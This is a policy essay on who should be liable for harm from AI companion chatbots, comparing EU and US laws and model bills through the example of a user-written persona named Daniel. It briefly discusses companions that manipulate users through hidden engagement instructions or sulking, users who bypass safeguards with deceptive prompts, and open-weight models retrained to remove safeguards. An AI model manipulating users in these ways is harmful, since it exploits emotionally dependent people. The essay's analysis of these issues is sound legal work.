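Courts divide blame case by case after someone has been harmed, but legislators have to decide in advance who must do what. They can make the operator responsible for everything its service generates, let an adult who designs a companion accept the ordinary risks, make each party responsible for what it controls, or impose heavier duties on romantic uses than on others. Most laws and bills combine these approaches.

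### The operator answers for whatever its service says

Three American consumer, privacy and children's groups want the strictest version of this rule. Their model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), would make a provider pay for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The rule would protect adults as well as children.

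The main argument for making the operator liable is that it knows far more than the user. It can test the model before release and compare thousands of accounts. It can also spread the cost of an injury over all its subscribers. Courts would not have to work out who wrote the text that produced a reply, or which line was responsible. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), points out that nobody praises a phone charger for its originality when it blows up. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants AI companies to pay for harm as other manufacturers do.

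Operators might ban all intimacy if they had to pay whenever a romance went badly, because a ban would be their cheapest option. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in the same month as Italy's order, although the order hadn't required it. Under a ban, adults would lose companions they valued, and some would switch to running companions on their own computers, where no service would refer them to a crisis line.

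How serious this danger is depends on what counts as an injury. Winters and colleagues define "covered harm" narrowly, as death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment, but they use the term only in their rules on assessing and reducing risk. Their liability rule refers to "any injury" without defining it, so a court might include heartbreak. If both sets of rules used the narrow definition, a company could offer romance without being liable for heartbreak alone. A small company might still decide that the risk of one lawsuit over a death was too great.

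### An adult who designs a companion accepts its ordinary risks

Sam Altman took roughly this position when he promised to treat adult users of ChatGPT like adults. Ambrose advises legislators not to restrict content, limit time or repeat what Ambrose calls the "addiction" narrative. That advice concerns children, so it only indirectly supports the case for adults.

Adults are free to choose unsuitable partners, and the law rarely compensates them when the relationship ends badly. Ana wrote the character she wanted, and at 38 she could reasonably resent a company that decided she shouldn't have him. A duty to protect Ana from herself would also intrude on her privacy, because the company could detect unhealthy dependence only by analysing her intimate conversations.

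A user who builds her companion's persona can accept only the risks she knows about, and she doesn't know about the app's hidden instruction to keep her talking. Many people also never decide to take the risk, because they didn't plan to start a romance.

Defenders can answer that the argument covers only the "ordinary" risks of a romance, such as sadness, disappointment and wasted evenings. A companion that pleads or sulks whenever the user says goodnight adds a different risk, unless she wrote it that way. The argument also covers only the person who designed the companion, since a stranger who picks the published Daniel from a list has seen just a greeting and perhaps a short description.

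### Each party answers for what it controls

This approach fits the evidence of shared control best. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a version for US states. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) treats the developer of a powerful model as its manufacturer. If the model is defective, distributors and deployers can be liable too, to the extent that their acts or omissions caused the harm. When dividing the cost, a court would consider what each party contributed and what it knew about the model's risks.

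Dividing responsibility according to control gives each party a reason to fix what it can. But each party can blame another, and the user struggles to prove her case because the companies hold the evidence. A company might also choose to control less, for instance by renting out its model without asking how it will be used.

The institute's main remedy is joint and several liability, which lets the injured person collect the full amount from any liable party. Suppose a court puts a user's loss at $1 million, assigns 60% to an app's operator and 40% to the model's developer, and the operator is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the user gets $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the whole $1 million and tries to recover $600,000 from the bankrupt operator. The model bill also requires developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years and lets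 a court draw conclusions against a developer whose records are missing.

Legislators could discourage companies from avoiding control by holding each party responsible for what it could reasonably have controlled. An operator could then not escape responsibility by choosing not to look for signs of a user's age.

The model bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a powerful model, even for themselves, which would include Ana. If her text helped cause a stranger's injury and a court found the model defective, she could in theory owe the full damages. An exemption for unpaid individuals would fix this without weakening the claim against the companies.

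### Romance carries heavier duties

People tell more secrets to a chatbot that plays a spouse than to one that fixes spreadsheets, and it has more influence over them. The law already places extra duties on doctors and teachers for similar reasons. A 2026 bill before the Vermont Legislature lists "to engage in a synthetic relationship" among the uses that bring an AI under its rules, along with running critical infrastructure and operating inside a medical device.

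When the user creates the role, however, the company may not know it exists. The company would have to either read people's chats to find out or end anything that looked like romance. JCOTS also concluded that the distinction between AI companions and general chatbots used for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. Agarwal and colleagues' Reddit data are consistent with this, since disruption of daily life was common with AI coaches.

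It is better to attach duties to features that the operator chooses. An operator knows, without reading any chats, whether its service keeps long-term memories or sends messages in a character's name. Berrick and Gray distinguish personalisation, which is how a system adapts to what it knows about a user, from personality, which is its human-like manner. They link personalisation mainly to privacy problems and personality to manipulation and emotional dependency, although tailored replies can also be addictive. A service with extensive memory but little personality would need strong data protection. If it also let users save a devoted boyfriend character, it would need safeguards against manipulation as well.

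### How European law divides the work

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as giving technical information to companies that build on their models. The companion app's operator is the app's provider, the company that rents out the model is the model's provider, and Ana is neither a provider nor a deployer while she talks to Daniel.

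Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Romance isn't a high-risk use, so a user who writes the Daniel persona can't become a provider this way. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its transparency rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

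The AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist MEP, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), and socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a reasonable objection to giving companies more duties, but the Act still doesn't entitle an injured person to money for treatment.

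The EU's revised product liability law fills part of the gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

The directive treats software, including online software, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court must presume a defect. Damage to psychological health counts only if it is medically recognised. Ana's grief over a changed Daniel would not be enough, though clinical depression might be.

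Several of the directive's rules suit companions that users build. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so a company can't avoid liability by pointing out that it sold Ana a work assistant. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A court may reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, but not because a third party was partly at fault. The company can't limit its liability by contract, so a clause capping damages at what Ana paid in a year would have no effect on such a claim.

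### The AI LEAD Act

In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal product liability bill for AI. It remains in committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937*. The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had been careful. The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress, which goes further than the EU directive and the Florida negligence rules described earlier.

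The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI, even for personal use, so Ana is one. A deployer is liable as a developer would be if they substantially modify the AI, or if they intentionally misuse it in a way that is contrary to its intended use and directly causes the harm.

A company might try to avoid liability by writing "not for romance" in its terms, so that any romantic use would count as misuse. The bill limits this tactic in two ways. A developer remains liable for a dangerous defect when people misuse its product in a reasonably foreseeable way, and terms that unreasonably limit liability are unenforceable.

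The bill also partly accepts the argument that adults take on ordinary risks. A developer need not warn about a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to someone under 18. Ana would lose a claim that nobody told her Daniel was artificial, but she might win one about a hidden instruction.

A House Democrat circulated another draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

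### Does writing a persona modify the product?

If writing the Daniel persona modified the chatbot, Ana might be responsible for him as a manufacturer would be. Technically it didn't, because her text changes the model's input but not its parameters.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not count "prompt engineering," "ordinary model-prompt configuration," or even routine fine-tuning as substantial alteration. A developer that blames someone else's alteration would have to prove both that it was substantial and that it caused the harm.

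Under the AI LEAD Act, a change is a substantial modification only if it alters the product's purpose, function or use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Ana typed Daniel's description into a box the company provides for such instructions. The company could reply that it had authorised a change of tone but not a marriage. But a company that publishes rules on emotional reliance has clearly anticipated that some users will become attached. A user who uses deceptive prompts to bypass a safeguard is in a weaker position, because the company forbids that.

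Where product safety law sets no threshold, the EU directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. On its own, this test would benefit a company that left romance out of its risk assessment. However, a person who modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they make the change outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply the product commercially. Ana does neither when she fills in a settings page. The EU's general product safety regulation also excludes changes that consumers make for their own use.

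Writing a persona is therefore better understood as using the product. A written persona can change the risk more than some retraining does. Instructions that turn a homework helper into a possessive husband, for example, matter more than fine-tuning on legal vocabulary. But every persona on a company's service runs on the company's own model, and the company can test how that model responds to such instructions. Responsibility should be divided differently when someone retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and sells access to it. That person has made a new product, and the EU directive would probably treat them as its manufacturer.

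### A duty to give notice of changes

None of the US companion laws described earlier requires a company to warn adults before it changes or closes a persona. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would let users download their chat logs at any time in a readable format, which would help Ana move Daniel elsewhere, but it would not require the company to warn her that she needs to move him.

EU consumer law already makes companies partly responsible for the changes they make to a companion. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company must give a consumer reasonable advance notice of any change that has more than a minor negative effect on her use of the product, and she can usually end the contract. No court appears to have decided whether a companion's loss of humour counts as such an effect.

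The new product liability directive helps only with accidents, since deliberately retiring a model is not a defect. If a defective update wiped Daniel's memories, Ana could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she could restore them from a backup for free. The directive excludes data that people also use professionally, so the company might dispute her claim for the notes about her shifts.

A workable rule would require operators to give users 30 days' notice, and let them export the persona and its memories, before retiring a model that runs saved personas, closing the service, or ceasing to allow romance. Companies adjust their models constantly, so requiring notice of every change would produce notices that users would ignore. The rule would also have to let operators fix a dangerous model at once and explain afterwards, because the EU directive keeps them liable for software under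 their control.

Thirty days' notice seems feasible for a large company, since OpenAI gave 90 days for o3. A small app that runs out of money may not last another month, but it could at least keep its export page open until it shuts down. An app that rents its model would also need the model's developer to give it enough notice to warn users in time.

### Six duties and four versions of Daniel

Given the objections to each approach, a combination is preferable. Duties should fall on whoever has control. Users should be able to claim from the operator first, without having to trace each reply to its source. Adults should bear the ordinary unhappiness of a romance they designed, but operators should take on more duties when they add features that deepen attachment.

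The table applies this to Daniel. "Law" means that at least one enacted law allocates the duty this way, though some of these laws take effect in 2027. "Proposal" means a bill or model bill, and "argument" means a conclusion from the reasoning above that goes beyond both the laws and the proposals.

| Duty | Companion app | Published character | General chatbot | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
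| Honesty about being an AI | Able: operator; developer through training. Answers: operator (law) | Able: service. Answers: service (law) | Able: company. Answers: company (law) | Able: Ana, who already knows. Answers: probably nobody (law) |
| Age checks | Able: operator. Answers: operator (law) | Able: service; Ana cannot. Answers: service (law) | Able: company. Answers: company (law) | Able: nobody reliably. Answers: probably nobody (law) |
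| Response to a crisis | Able: operator; developer through training. Answers: operator (law); developer for a defective model (proposal) | Able: service. Answers: service (law) | Able: company. Answers: company (law) | Able: developer, before release. Answers: developer for a defective model (proposal) |
| Avoiding manipulation | Able: operator and developer. Answers: operator (law for minors; argument for adults) | Able: service; Ana in part. Answers: service (law for minors; argument for adults); Ana for deliberate abuse (argument) | Able: company; Ana in part. Answers: company (law for minors); for adults, company except for traits Ana chose (argument) | Able: Ana; developer before release. Answers: Ana for ordinary effects on herself (argument) |
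| Protecting intimate data | Able: operator and developer. Answers: each for what it holds (law in the EU) | Able: service for chats; Ana for her description. Answers: service (law in the EU); Ana for private facts she publishes (argument) | Able: company. Answers: company (law in the EU) | Able: Ana. Answers: Ana (argument) |
| Notice before a change or closure | Able: operator, if the developer warns it. Answers: operator (partly law in the EU; otherwise argument) | Able: service. Answers: service (partly law in the EU; otherwise argument) | Able: company. Answers: company (partly law in the EU; otherwise argument) | No notice needed, since only Ana can change him |

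For adults, EU law also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but the ban doesn't cover milder pressure, such as a companion sulking when the user goes to bed.

### The published character

When Daniel harms a stranger, the service should pay the stranger in full, even if Ana's description contributed. The EU directive requires this if the service is defective, because a manufacturer can't reduce compensation by blaming a third party. A US jury could assign Ana a share that the stranger might never collect. The European rule is better here because the stranger probably can't find Ana, and Ana can't see the conversations or test how the service's model plays her character.

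Ana probably isn't a manufacturer under the directive, because information doesn't count as a product and a page describing a man who restores boats is information. She also supplies it for free, as a hobby. Some authors sell characters, as one of Ma and colleagues' interviewees discovered, and they have a weaker claim to be treated as hobbyists.

Winters and colleagues' model bill is less clear about users who write characters. It defines a provider as any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot". Someone who writes a character arguably creates a chatbot, and would then have to give strangers hourly notices and compensate them for any injury. The drafters presumably had companies in mind, and an express exemption for character authors would prevent this misreading.

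Authors should bear some responsibility. Someone who writes a character to talk lonely people out of their savings has done something wrong, whichever model generates the dialogue. Ordinary fraud and negligence law can deal with such an author, and the service can remove the character. If Ana only made Daniel too devoted, removing him or toning him down is enough.

A service that can't review millions of descriptions could still test the most popular characters closely and screen the rest with an automatic filter. Kieserman and colleagues found that the most popular characters receive vastly more messages than typical ones, so testing them would cover a large share of what users read.

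### The small app on another company's model

The app's operator should bear responsibility first because it chose to sell romance, wrote the hidden instruction and decides when Daniel sends Ana a message. But the operator may be a handful of people who can't retrain the model and couldn't pay compensation for a serious injury.

A 2025 bill before the Rhode Island Legislature defines an "integrator" as a company that builds someone else's AI into its own product without developing or substantially modifying it. The bill concerns high-risk AI, but the category also fits the operator of a companion app built on another company's model well. The operator gives the model hidden instructions, so it is more than a user, but it has less control over the model than the developer does.

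Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, the operator is the manufacturer of the app and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the user can claim the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design. So if Ana became ill because the app kept messaging her whenever she tried to stay away, only the operator would pay. If the model also disregarded a plain statement that she was in danger, both might be liable.

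The AI LEAD Act protects Ana less well when the deployer is bankrupt. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer can be made to pay in its place, but the bill has no matching rule for the reverse case. A small app is much more likely to fail than the company that rents it a model, and if it did, Ana would have to prove that the developer was itself at fault.

Contracts can make the imbalance worse. The Future of Life Institute objects that developers routinely push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test the model, and its bill would void clauses that make those companies cover the developer's costs. OpenAI's business terms include such a clause. Voiding these clauses seems right when a fault in the model caused the harm, but a developer should still be able to recover money from an app company whose instructions caused it.

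If model developers shared liability for harm caused by companion apps, they would probably stop renting models to those apps or require them to carry insurance. Some apps would close, which would be a real loss to their users. That loss is the strongest reason to limit the developer's liability to defects in the model and abuses it knew about and could have stopped. But if the developer had no liability, a family could win its case against a small app and receive almost nothing.

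### The home computer

When Ana runs the companion on her own computer, she does nearly everything an operator does. She should therefore be responsible for its ordinary effects on her, which in practice means that nobody compensates her. The EU directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, but a manufacturer that never supplied the product commercially has a defence. Ana would not need that defence, because any claim for harm to herself would be against herself.

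The harder issue is what the developer of an open-weight model owes her. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project would qualify, but a large company that gives away a model to promote its business might not, because the directive can treat free supply as commercial. It is also doubtful whether a model counts as open-source if its licence restricts how people may use it.

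The Future of Life Institute would go further and keep developers liable even after other people modify their models, if the developers should have known that release would enable the modification. Since anyone can retrain a model once its parameters are public, a developer could hardly deny knowing this. The rule would give companies a strong reason to test for danger before release, but also a strong reason not to make parameters public at all. In that case, people like Ana would lose the only kind of companion that no company can monitor or take away.

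A narrower rule would hold the developer liable for serious defects that were in the model at release and appear in ordinary use, such as a tendency to encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. The developer wouldn't be liable for Ana telling Daniel to disagree less, or for a stranger training the safeguards out.

That still leaves nobody to check her age or notice a crisis. A law could fix this only by making her computer report on her conversations, which would remove the privacy that led her to run Daniel at home. If she lets her friends talk to him over the internet, they depend on her settings and storage. She then has an operator's control over their conversations, and should take on at least the duties of honesty and care with their data.
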